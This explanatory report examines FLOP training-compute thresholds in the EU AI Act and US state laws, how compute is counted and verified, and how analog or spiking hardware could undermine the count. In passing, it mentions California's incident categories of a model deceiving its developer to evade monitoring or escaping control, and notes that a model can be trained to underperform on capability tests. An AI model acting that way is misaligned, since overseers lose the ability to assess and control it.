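# Alternatives to FLOP thresholds for deciding which AI models and developers are regulated, when hardware may change

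## What is a FLOP threshold, and which laws use one?

A FLOP threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law regulates an AI model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. If a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), for example, its obligations apply only when a developer used more than that to train a model. The European Union and three American states have enacted laws with such a threshold, all aimed at the small group of general-purpose models that need the most computation to train.

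A law's trigger is the test that decides whether it applies. For advanced AI models, the usual trigger became the number of operations used in training, because developers can estimate it before training starts and because models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. Today's models train on digital chips, which compute in discrete arithmetic steps that can be counted. Engineers are also developing analog chips, which compute with continuous electrical currents, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate nervous systems and often compute with brief pulses. If large training runs moved to analog or neuromorphic chips, it would no longer be obvious what to count. Lawmakers would then need to replace or supplement the operation count, and the alternatives differ considerably in which models they would cover and how easily a regulator or developer could tell whether they applied.

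### Operations, totals and speeds

An operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Computers can store a number as an integer, which is a whole number, or as a floating-point number, which works like scientific notation. For a floating-point number, the computer stores some digits and, separately, an exponent that sets the position of the point, so the same few bytes can hold 0.00031 or 3,100,000. That range suits AI training, where very small and fairly large values occur together. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) observe that most training now uses floating-point operations but that this could change, so they prefer the general term "operations".

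A model consists of many numerical values, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, the developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly. Each pass requires operations, and the model's training compute is the total number performed during training, regardless of how long training takes.

A chip's speed is a different quantity, the number of operations it can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; chip speed would then be the speedometer reading. The abbreviations are nearly the same. FLOP/s and FLOPS usually mean operations per second, while many legal summaries write FLOPs for the total number of operations.

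Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an Nvidia processor for AI work. It can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. A single A100 would take about ten thousand years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand of them would take about a year (longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their rated speed). A faster chip would finish the same job sooner but perform the same number of operations, so buying better hardware does not take a developer over a FLOP threshold unless the developer also uses it to perform more operations.

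For one common type of model there is a rule of thumb that gives the total without any knowledge of the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. The rule holds for dense transformers. The transformer is the design behind nearly all large language models, and a dense one uses all of its parameters on every token. To process a token during training, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to the six in the rule.

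Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold but only a little over a third of California's.

The rule is rough. It leaves out some of the computation transformers use to relate the tokens of a long text to one another, and it covers only the main training run. For "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, the rule must be adjusted to count only the parameters used for a given token. None of this matters much for a model whose training compute is a tenth of a threshold or ten times it.

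### The laws and their units

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. The order required companies to notify the federal government when they trained, or planned to train, a model above that figure, to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and to share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It also set a threshold for computing clusters, measured in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, but California's legislature has also used the figure, in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which he signed a year later.

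| Law | Threshold | Unit in the text | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 | "floating point operations" | in force since August 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 | "integer or floating-point operations" | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | more than 10^26 | "integer or floating-point operations" | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 10^26 | "integer or floating-point operations" | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

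All four laws have been enacted, but only the European and Californian ones are in effect at the end of 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the effective dates for the state laws.

Read literally, only the American phrase covers training done in whole-number arithmetic. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as reproduced in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*. The American and European phrases both make sense only if training consists of separate operations on numbers in a digital format.

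California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that only predicts protein folding would presumably fall outside the law, however much computation its training used. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word.

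The laws differ slightly in who counts as a "frontier developer". In California and New York, the term covers a person who has begun training such a model and "intends to use" the necessary computing power, so a company can be regulated before it has used that much. The Illinois definition does not mention intention, but it also covers a developer who "initiates the training".

Under the state laws, the threshold is part of the definition. The European Union's *AI Act* instead presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which would place it in the class "with systemic risk". This presumption is one step in a longer procedure, which also lets the European Commission classify models by decision.

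The US federal government has moved away from a fixed compute threshold. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that sets up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. According to a July 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq, the order specifies no amount of compute and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models it covers. The same briefing reports only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections hold, the state laws will apply to more than a few companies' largest projects within a few years, even if no legislature amends them.

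### What a covered developer has to do

The Californian law has two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a loss of control over a model, resulting in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

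Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

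New York and Illinois shorten the general deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and make large developers file disclosure statements with the state. Illinois also requires large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance each year from 2028, which Latham & Watkins describes as the first such mandate in the United States. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

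In the European Union, the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines it runs on.

### A first filter

These duties apply whether or not a model has been found to be dangerous, and crossing 10^26 operations does not in itself prevent anyone in California from releasing a model. The law requires the developer to investigate the risk. Its frontier AI framework must describe how it sets its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them. A simple count of operations therefore identifies which developers must investigate, and the investigation, which takes more work, assesses whether there is cause for concern.

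Heim and Koessler defend using training compute as an "initial filter". They argue that it is easy to calculate, that developers can estimate it in advance, and that outsiders such as data center owners can help confirm it. They also draw on scaling laws, the regularities researchers have found between a model's training compute and its error in predicting data. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and more capable models can do more harm if misused and have more people relying on them.

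According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, prediction error changes fairly smoothly with compute, but practical abilities change much less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP the scores rose well above chance. Some researchers think such leaps are an artefact of tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. The article replies that nearly correct answers are useless in many real tasks, which seems right. In either case, the FLOP count cannot be used to predict which abilities a new model will have.

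Hooker questioned whether compute closely tracks risk and warned that thresholds could soon be out of date. In their response, Heim and Koessler concede much of this, including that some models with very high training compute may be of little concern and some with low compute may be dangerous. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. The law journal article cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Heim and Koessler argue that capability tests and risk estimates are closer to what lawmakers care about, but are much harder to carry out and come too late to serve as the first step.

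This is a good argument for using a threshold as a filter, but it would be a poor argument for using one as a ban. When a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer pays for an unnecessary assessment. The opposite error is worse, because the later tests apply only to models above the threshold, so a dangerous model below it may go unexamined. A dangerous model trained on a machine whose work does not count as "operations" would be missed in this way.

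The European and Californian laws both provide for revision. The European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A replacement for the FLOP count would have to do reasonably well on the same points.

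Four replacements recur in the debate. A capability-based trigger would cover models with certain capabilities, as shown by tests or judged by an authority. Effective compute would express a model's performance as the training compute that an older reference method would have needed to match it. A training-cost threshold would cover models that cost more than a set amount to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 combined a cost threshold with a compute threshold, covering a newly trained model only if its training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. A company-based trigger would depend on the developer's revenue or spending, which the three states already use to decide who bears the heavier duties.

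## How easily can a FLOP count be checked, and how clear is it in law?

California's annual review covers both advance notice for developers and verification by outsiders, and a rule may provide one without the other. A threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to understand, but people outside the company may be unable to tell whether a developer has crossed it. If the government publishes an official list of regulated models, anyone can look up a model, but its developer finds out that it is regulated only when the list is published.

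### Verifiability and legal clarity

Verifiability is how far someone other than the developer can establish whether a model or company meets a trigger. It depends on who holds the evidence, when the evidence exists, how large the error is, and whether an outsider can repeat the measurement. A weight limit for lorries on a bridge is easy to verify because the police can weigh a lorry before it crosses, the error is small, and the driver's own expert can weigh it again. A rule against driving after less than six hours' sleep is hard to verify because only the driver knows how long he slept, and nobody can measure it afterwards.

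Legal clarity is how far a developer can tell in advance, from the published law, whether the law applies to it. Lawyers discuss this in terms of rules and standards, which the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished by timing in his 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, a court or agency works out the content afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to find the right number, but less to apply. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the extra work when the same question comes up often, and that standards suit rare and varied cases.

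Many developers need a quick way to confirm that the law does not apply to them. This favours a rule, even though few models have come near 10^26 operations and a standard might therefore seem the better choice on Kaplow's reasoning. The European Commission uses similar reasoning in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) to support a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which indicates whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission wanted a condition that the many companies facing this question could check easily.

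The AI Act sets a standard, "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to move as models improve. A developer planning a model cannot know how the model will compare with its rivals on release, but it knows roughly how much computation it will pay for. The Act therefore adds a bright-line rule (a rule with a sharp boundary) at 10^25 operations.

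Clarity matters more when a law carries penalties. US courts can strike down a law under the Constitution's guarantee of due process if it is so vague that people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it means, although they are more lenient with business regulation than with criminal law. EU courts apply a similar principle of legal certainty. Because the state laws impose fines, developers can fairly expect to know beforehand whether they are frontier developers. A threshold of "more than 10^26 operations" gives them that notice, provided they also know which operations to include.

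Constitutions limit how far a legislature can let an agency decide which models to regulate instead of setting a number itself. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, though federal courts have applied this test leniently since the 1930s. State constitutions have their own versions of the test. In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets lawmakers delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and whom a law covers is arguably essential. A number in the statute avoids most of these problems because the legislature has set the threshold itself, even if an agency may later adjust it.

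### Counting from the chips and from the model

The AI Act sets a threshold in floating-point operations but gives no method for counting them. The European Commission's guidelines describe two methods. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

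The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

training compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend some time waiting for data or for another calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation in language model training at 20% to 60%.

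In the architecture-based method, the developer uses the model's design to work out how many operations it takes to run one piece of data through the model and adjust the parameters, then multiplies by the number of times this happens in training. For a large dense transformer, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Whichever method a developer uses, every operation counts equally, including operations on shorter, less precise numbers, which a chip can perform faster.

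The hardware-based method uses data centre logs and invoices, which show how many chips a developer used and for how long. Calculating from the model's design requires the parameter count and the amount of training data, which are in the developer's own design documents and which companies often treat as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware-based method, which is simple, reveals less about the model, and works for any training technique as long as the developer controls the hardware. But it cannot separate two jobs running on the same chip, so it is a poor fit for a law that counts some kinds of computation and exempts others.

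Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how the methods compare. The rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed calculation reported by Erben and colleagues, which allows for the long texts in part of the training data, gives about 6% more. They also report that Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, Nvidia chips that each have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The hardware calculation in the table below also assumes a run of 80 days and, in the middle case, 40% utilisation.

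| Method | Inputs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, rule of thumb | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Architecture, detailed | the same, plus the lengths of the training texts | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 16,384 chips, 80 days, 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 20% utilisation | the same chips and time | 2.2 × 10^25 |
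| Hardware, 60% utilisation | the same chips and time | 6.7 × 10^25 |

With utilisation at 40%, the hardware result is about 18% above the rule of thumb. But utilisation alone can change the answer by a factor of three, and it is the input an outsider is least likely to know. The European Commission has to guess it in its worked examples. It assumes 50% for an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 20% the total would be 2.6 × 10^23.

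Every figure in the table is above the European threshold and below the American one, so these differences don't change the legal position of Llama 3.1 405B. The choice of method matters for a model close to a threshold. Erben and colleagues applied both methods to 23 models with enough published information and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They cite earlier work that put the largest difference at a factor of about two. A developer that calculates 8 × 10^24 operations from the architecture and 1.12 × 10^25 from the hardware could report the lower figure and stay under the European threshold.

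The Commission would probably have to accept this. It lets developers choose their method, as long as the estimate is, in the developer's "best judgement", accurate to within 30%. If the true total were 9.5 × 10^24, both figures above would be within that margin. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures and use their geometric mean, which here is also about 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. That would at least stop developers from picking the more convenient method. The Commission requires developers to document their assumptions and to describe their approach when they notify it. It also asks for the total to two significant figures, which is more precise than a 30% margin can support.

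With that margin, the true total could be on either side of the line for any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. That range is narrow compared with the growth of the largest training runs, which has been four- to fivefold a year, but a developer hoping to avoid the law would aim for it.

### What a developer knows before training

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, so the developer has to reserve them beforehand. The European Commission therefore expects an estimate of the computation before the main run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is lower, the developer must keep tracking computation while it develops the model, because later training can take the total over the threshold.

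Erben and colleagues describe what developers probably know at each stage before training. Companies publish little about their planning, so the timetable is partly inference. Three to twelve months before training, a developer knows the maximum computing capacity it could use. One to three months before, it has a rough idea of the model's design and how much data it will need. Small-scale experiments in the last six weeks make the compute estimate more reliable, and in the final two weeks the developer commits its chips and settles the configuration. Erben and colleagues propose that it notify the Commission then, when the estimate is fairly certain and most of the computation is still to come.

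This early warning is a strength of the FLOP count, since nobody can test a model before it exists. But it depends on training having a clear beginning. If a company continuously updates the same model, its total may gradually pass the threshold without the company ever making a single decision to cross it.

### How training compute ranks against other measures

Heim and Koessler judge possible measures by how closely they correlate with risk, how easy they are to measure, how hard they are to circumvent, whether they are available before training and release, whether outsiders can verify them, and how closely they track a model's cost. They include cost to keep the burden on companies that can afford it. They also consider how often a threshold would need updating. The table gives their ratings for some of the measures on the criteria most relevant to enforcement.

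| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training? | External verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | medium | high | high | yes | high |
| Number of parameters | low to medium | high | medium | yes | high |
| Capability evaluations | medium to high | medium | low to medium | no, only before release | medium |
| Effective compute | medium to high | medium | medium | no, only before release | medium |
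| Number of users | high for some risks, low for others | high | high | no, sometimes before release | medium |
| Risk estimates | high | low | medium | yes | medium |

The rating for circumvention is based on the argument that cutting training compute to stay below a threshold usually produces a weaker model, which is less of a concern. By contrast, a developer can train a model to do badly on a capability test without losing the ability being tested. The argument holds only while the developer's algorithms stay the same.

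Heim and Koessler call the table a "first-pass ranking". The ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements. They also don't weight the columns, so a lawmaker who cared mostly about risk could use the same table to argue for capability evaluations. The table has no rows for training cost and company revenue, two of the alternatives to a FLOP threshold.

The "high" rating for external verification should also be read with caution, because Heim and Koessler write of the "possibility" that cloud companies and other outsiders could confirm a developer's figure, and do not describe a regulator that has done so. Heim is also an author of the study for the Joint Research Centre, so the favourable view of training compute in both works should not count as two independent opinions.

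### What belongs in the count

The arithmetic is simple once a developer knows which computation to include, but experts disagree about what to include, and their disagreement can affect the count far more than a 30% margin. The European Commission considers a model to be the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities, through anything the developer does to it afterwards. As a rule, the developer should count all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

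Developers often train a model on text that another model has produced. Under the guidelines, they must count the computation used to generate that text, including text they discard, unless the text is publicly available. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Developers can leave out safety tests and failed experiments, even if the experiments taught their engineers how to train the final model more efficiently.

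A FLOP count can also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A developer could therefore train a parent with 10^26 operations and use it to teach a small model whose own total stays below 10^25, even though much of the small model's ability would come from the uncounted computation. A practical reason to exclude the parent is that several small models may learn from it, but excluding it weakens the link between the count and what the small model can do.

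Within about a year, Heim co-wrote two papers with different definitions of the computation to count, and both definitions were reasonable at the time. In the first, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, because the scaling laws they relied on describe pre-training and because developers fine-tune a model so often that repeated counting would be a burden. They also thought leaving out fine-tuning would make little difference. It usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. In the second, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. They cited an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, mainly to improve its reasoning.

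A FLOP count can depend heavily on which operations the definition includes. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move and then training on the results. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it about 10^11, so the total is more than 500 times larger if it includes the games. They would count the games, because these were tailored to the program's abilities at the time and would have been of little use for training another program. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model and would fall outside the laws. But developers now train language models in a similar way, by having them produce many answers and learn from the good ones.

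The count also depends on how combined models are treated. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and combines their parameters into one larger model. The Commission would count the training of all ten, about 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, about 10^25, arguing that joining models does not usually create abilities that none of them had. They admit that a developer could exploit their approach by assembling a large model from many slightly smaller ones.

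California's definition covers later training as well as the original run, but does not mention generated training data or distillation, or set a margin of error. A developer well below 10^26 FLOP can ignore these gaps. One close to the threshold must do some guesswork to calculate its total, though this is a smaller problem than having to interpret a standard.

### Who checks the developer's figure

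Regulators need more than an agreed definition to verify a FLOP count, because developers supply nearly all the numbers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all relied on figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

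The finding matters most for the EU. Ansari's American example is President Biden's revoked executive order, and the British government tests models by voluntary agreement, so it has no legal threshold to enforce. But the newer state laws do not seem to fill the gap. The annual audits in Illinois will apply only to large developers that the law already covers, so they would miss a company that wrongly places itself below 10^26 FLOP.

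The European Commission has the legal power to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and, under the timetable in its guidelines, impose fines from 2 August 2026 of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could also ask a developer for both kinds of estimate and compare them with the electricity used in training. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and a developer that wanted to deceive the Commission could adjust its figures until they agreed. A regulator working from these documents would probably notice if a company reported a tenth of its true total, but probably not if it had used 1.5 × 10^25 operations and reported 9 × 10^24.

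Self-reporting is common in law. Taxpayers declare their own income, for example, and this works tolerably well because employers and banks separately report many of the same payments. For training compute, the nearest equivalent is the cloud company that rents out the chips. To bill its customers, it already records how many chips they use, of what type and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. Researchers have also built software that detects AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested whether it still works when a customer tries to disguise a training run.

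Cloud records would give a regulator an upper limit on a customer's training compute, which is often all it needs, but they are difficult to get. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to cloud companies' data, and note that about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe. The records are a less reliable check when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and if a developer owns its data centers, the regulator has no cloud provider to ask. A customer could also hide its total compute by splitting its work among several providers.

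A developer might also fail to report a run. Governments could look for unreported runs by requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, or by keeping a register of big computing clusters. They could also investigate models that perform much better than their declared compute would suggest, though a better algorithm would produce the same pattern. Employees who report violations of the AI Act already have protection under EU law, and a single well-placed employee may know more than any of these methods would reveal. Large clusters are hard to hide because they draw so much power. But regulators cannot tell from electricity use alone whether a cluster is training AI or running something else, such as a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm.

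Most of the verifiability that Heim and Koessler credit to training compute has therefore not yet been realized in practice. The evidence exists, and companies other than the developer hold some of it, which is an advantage over a measure that leaves no physical trace. But regulators lack routine access to that evidence and a way to measure the computation themselves.

The most direct way to check a FLOP count would be a tamper-resistant meter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. The meter would also record only the operations it was built to count, so a chip that computed differently would need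 a different meter and possibly a different unit of measurement.

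## What happens to the count on hardware that works differently?

New hardware can affect a FLOP threshold in three ways. It can make operations cheaper, so that more developers can afford enough of them to be regulated. It can use shorter numbers, which are easier to multiply, although each multiplication adds just as much to the total. Or it can compute with analog currents, light or pulses, and then there may be no separate operations to count. Chip makers have been making the first two changes for years. Analog and neuromorphic chips are much further from use in large training runs, but only they could leave regulators without an operation count to compare with the threshold.

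### Cheaper operations

Developers train most large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), digital chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 that perform many calculations at once. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on GPUs for machine learning doubles every 2.1 years. They put the chip cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and later training. If the trend continued, the same run would cost $35 million after about two years and $7 million after seven, which is what they estimate a run of 10^25 operations costs at 2024 prices.

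Cheaper chips let more developers reach the threshold, but they don't change what the count means. With the same software and data, a model trained with 10^26 operations should be about as capable whether the developer paid $70 million or $7 million. Heim and Koessler see the wider access as a reason to raise the threshold over time, because smaller developers would find the legal duties harder to bear and regulators would have more companies to oversee. Both reasons concern the burden of regulation. The models would be no safer, and more people could make them.

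Legislators can deal with falling prices by changing the number and keeping the unit, as the AI Act already lets the European Commission do. (A threshold set in dollars has more trouble with falling prices, since the same model can drop below it.)

### Shorter numbers

A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits, and each extra bit doubles how many values the number can take. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 values, eight allow 256 and four allow 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and roughly double that for 8-bit numbers.

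Developers can train models using numbers with few bits if they keep more bits for the most sensitive steps. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format, with accuracy close to that of an 8-bit version. The rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for both versions, because it uses only the number of parameters and tokens.

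The extra speed becomes a problem when a developer uses it to perform more operations. Suppose a cluster can perform 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers in three months. With 8-bit numbers, it could perform up to 1.2 × 10^26 in the same time. The developer could cross the American threshold without buying more chips, even though each operation handles half as many bits.

This is a fault in the count only if the rounding harms the model so much that the total exaggerates what the developer has achieved. If the rounding does little harm, the developer has trained a larger model, or trained it on more data, and the total ought to rise. Counting all operations equally is therefore less crude than it looks, at least for the formats that developers choose because they work well. A lawmaker who wanted to give less weight to operations on short numbers would need to know how much each format reduces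 capability, and that changes as training methods improve.

### One weighted sum on three machines

Neural networks spend most of their time on one calculation, the weighted sum. An artificial neuron receives a set of inputs, multiplies each by a parameter called a weight, and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With 1,000 inputs, a GPU performs 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, or 1,999 operations. Engineers usually count 2,000, because the chip does each multiplication together with an addition to a running total, and by convention this single step, called a multiply-accumulate, counts as two operations. The count therefore depends partly on convention even for a GPU, but everyone in the industry follows the same one and the difference is trivial.

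An analog memory array uses voltages and currents to compute a weighted sum of its inputs. The array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into one wire, where they add together. A converter at the end of the wire turns the total into a digital number.

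The array never performs a multiplication as a separate step. Each sum appears as soon as the currents settle, and a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produces 1,000 sums at once. A GPU would need almost two million operations to do the same. An inspector would find no separate arithmetic operations to count inside the array, and would get 1,000 by counting the conversions at its edge. Because analog currents are noisy, the operator might take four readings and average them, which would quadruple the conversions without changing the mathematics. Some optical chips work on a similar principle, using light instead of current.

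In a spiking chip, neurons send one another brief, identical pulses. Each neuron keeps a running total, to which it adds a connection's weight whenever a pulse arrives over that connection. Once the total passes a set level, the neuron sends out a pulse. The neuron doesn't need to multiply, because a pulse is either present or absent. In one common scheme, a larger input produces more pulses, and a connection that carries no pulse requires no work.

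Suppose the chip spreads the same 1,000 inputs over 20 time steps, and 5% of the connections carry a pulse in each step. The neuron then performs 50 additions per step, or 1,000 in total. Data that triggered more pulses would require more additions, even with the same model. A GPU that simulated every time step without skipping the connections that carry no pulse would need nearly 40,000 operations. Many spiking chips are digital and perform these additions on whole numbers. In an analog version, each pulse adds charge to a capacitor, so again there is no arithmetic to count.

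| Machine | What it does for one sum of 1,000 inputs | Arithmetic operations it performs | Digital operations for the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1,000 multiplications, 999 additions | 1,999 | 1,999 |
| Analog memory array | adds currents on a wire, converts the total once | none in the array | 1,999 |
| Digital spiking chip, in the example above | adds a weight for each pulse | 1,000 | 1,999 for the sum, or 39,980 to imitate all 20 steps |

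A law could avoid the zero in the table by counting equivalent operations, meaning those a digital computer would need for the same mathematics. The rule of thumb already does this for a standard transformer, since it uses no information about the chip. If a developer trained such a model on analog arrays with the usual algorithm, the rule would give the same count as it would for digital chips.

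The hardware-based method would be harder to apply, because it requires the chip's peak speed in operations per second, and an analog array has no such figure until someone decides what counts as an operation. Regulators would then lose the method that Erben and colleagues prefer, and would depend on design details that companies like to keep secret. Outside monitoring could also become harder. Ansari describes a proposal to recognise AI workloads by their high share of multiply-accumulate operations among all instructions, but an analog array might not show that pattern.

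The number of equivalent operations is also not well defined for a machine that does not run a standard network. Some analog designs let a physical system settle into a stable state and read that state as the answer. To simulate this on a GPU, a programmer has to divide the settling process into short time steps, and halving their length doubles the number of operations. Since no step length is uniquely correct, the law would have to specify how accurate the simulation must be, or the count could come out at almost any value.

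These problems are still remote in 2026. The frontier models whose hardware is publicly known were trained on GPUs or similar digital chips, and even researchers who design language models for unusual hardware tend to train them on GPUs. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel and colleagues adapted two models of roughly one and four billion parameters to tolerate the noise of analog memory, and tested them with simulated noise. Llama 3.1 405B is about a hundred times as large as the bigger one. They aimed only to run trained models on analog chips, which is easier than training them there because training keeps changing the weights, and analog cells are slow and imprecise to rewrite. The *SpikingBrain Technical Report* (2025) describes models with up to 76 billion parameters that imitate the pulses of nervous systems, but they were trained on hundreds of GPUs. The on-chip meters in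 Ansari's 2026 review are likewise designed for digital AI chips. Frontier training on analog or spiking hardware is probably several generations of chips away, so lawmakers have time to prepare.

### Would the word "operations" be enough?

In a footnote on the AI Act, Heim and Koessler advise the European Union to adopt the general term "operations", which they use themselves. They say this would be more future-proof and would match the American executive order, making it easier for regulators to cooperate.

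The proposal only partly matches the American order, whose phrase was "integer or floating-point operations". But it would close a gap in the European threshold by counting whole-number arithmetic. It would also count the additions in a digital spiking chip, which the American phrase already seems to cover.

With a broader word, a developer would need to know whether to count other work that computers do, such as comparing numbers, copying them and manipulating single bits. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a transformer that does without matrix multiplication, the bulk calculation of weighted sums that makes up most of a GPU's work. Its designers reached about three billion parameters with comparable performance and up to ten times less memory use. Replacing multiplications with additions may lower a model's count even if the developer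 trains it just as thoroughly. This is a software change that works on ordinary chips, and Harned thought it easier to apply than new low-power hardware.

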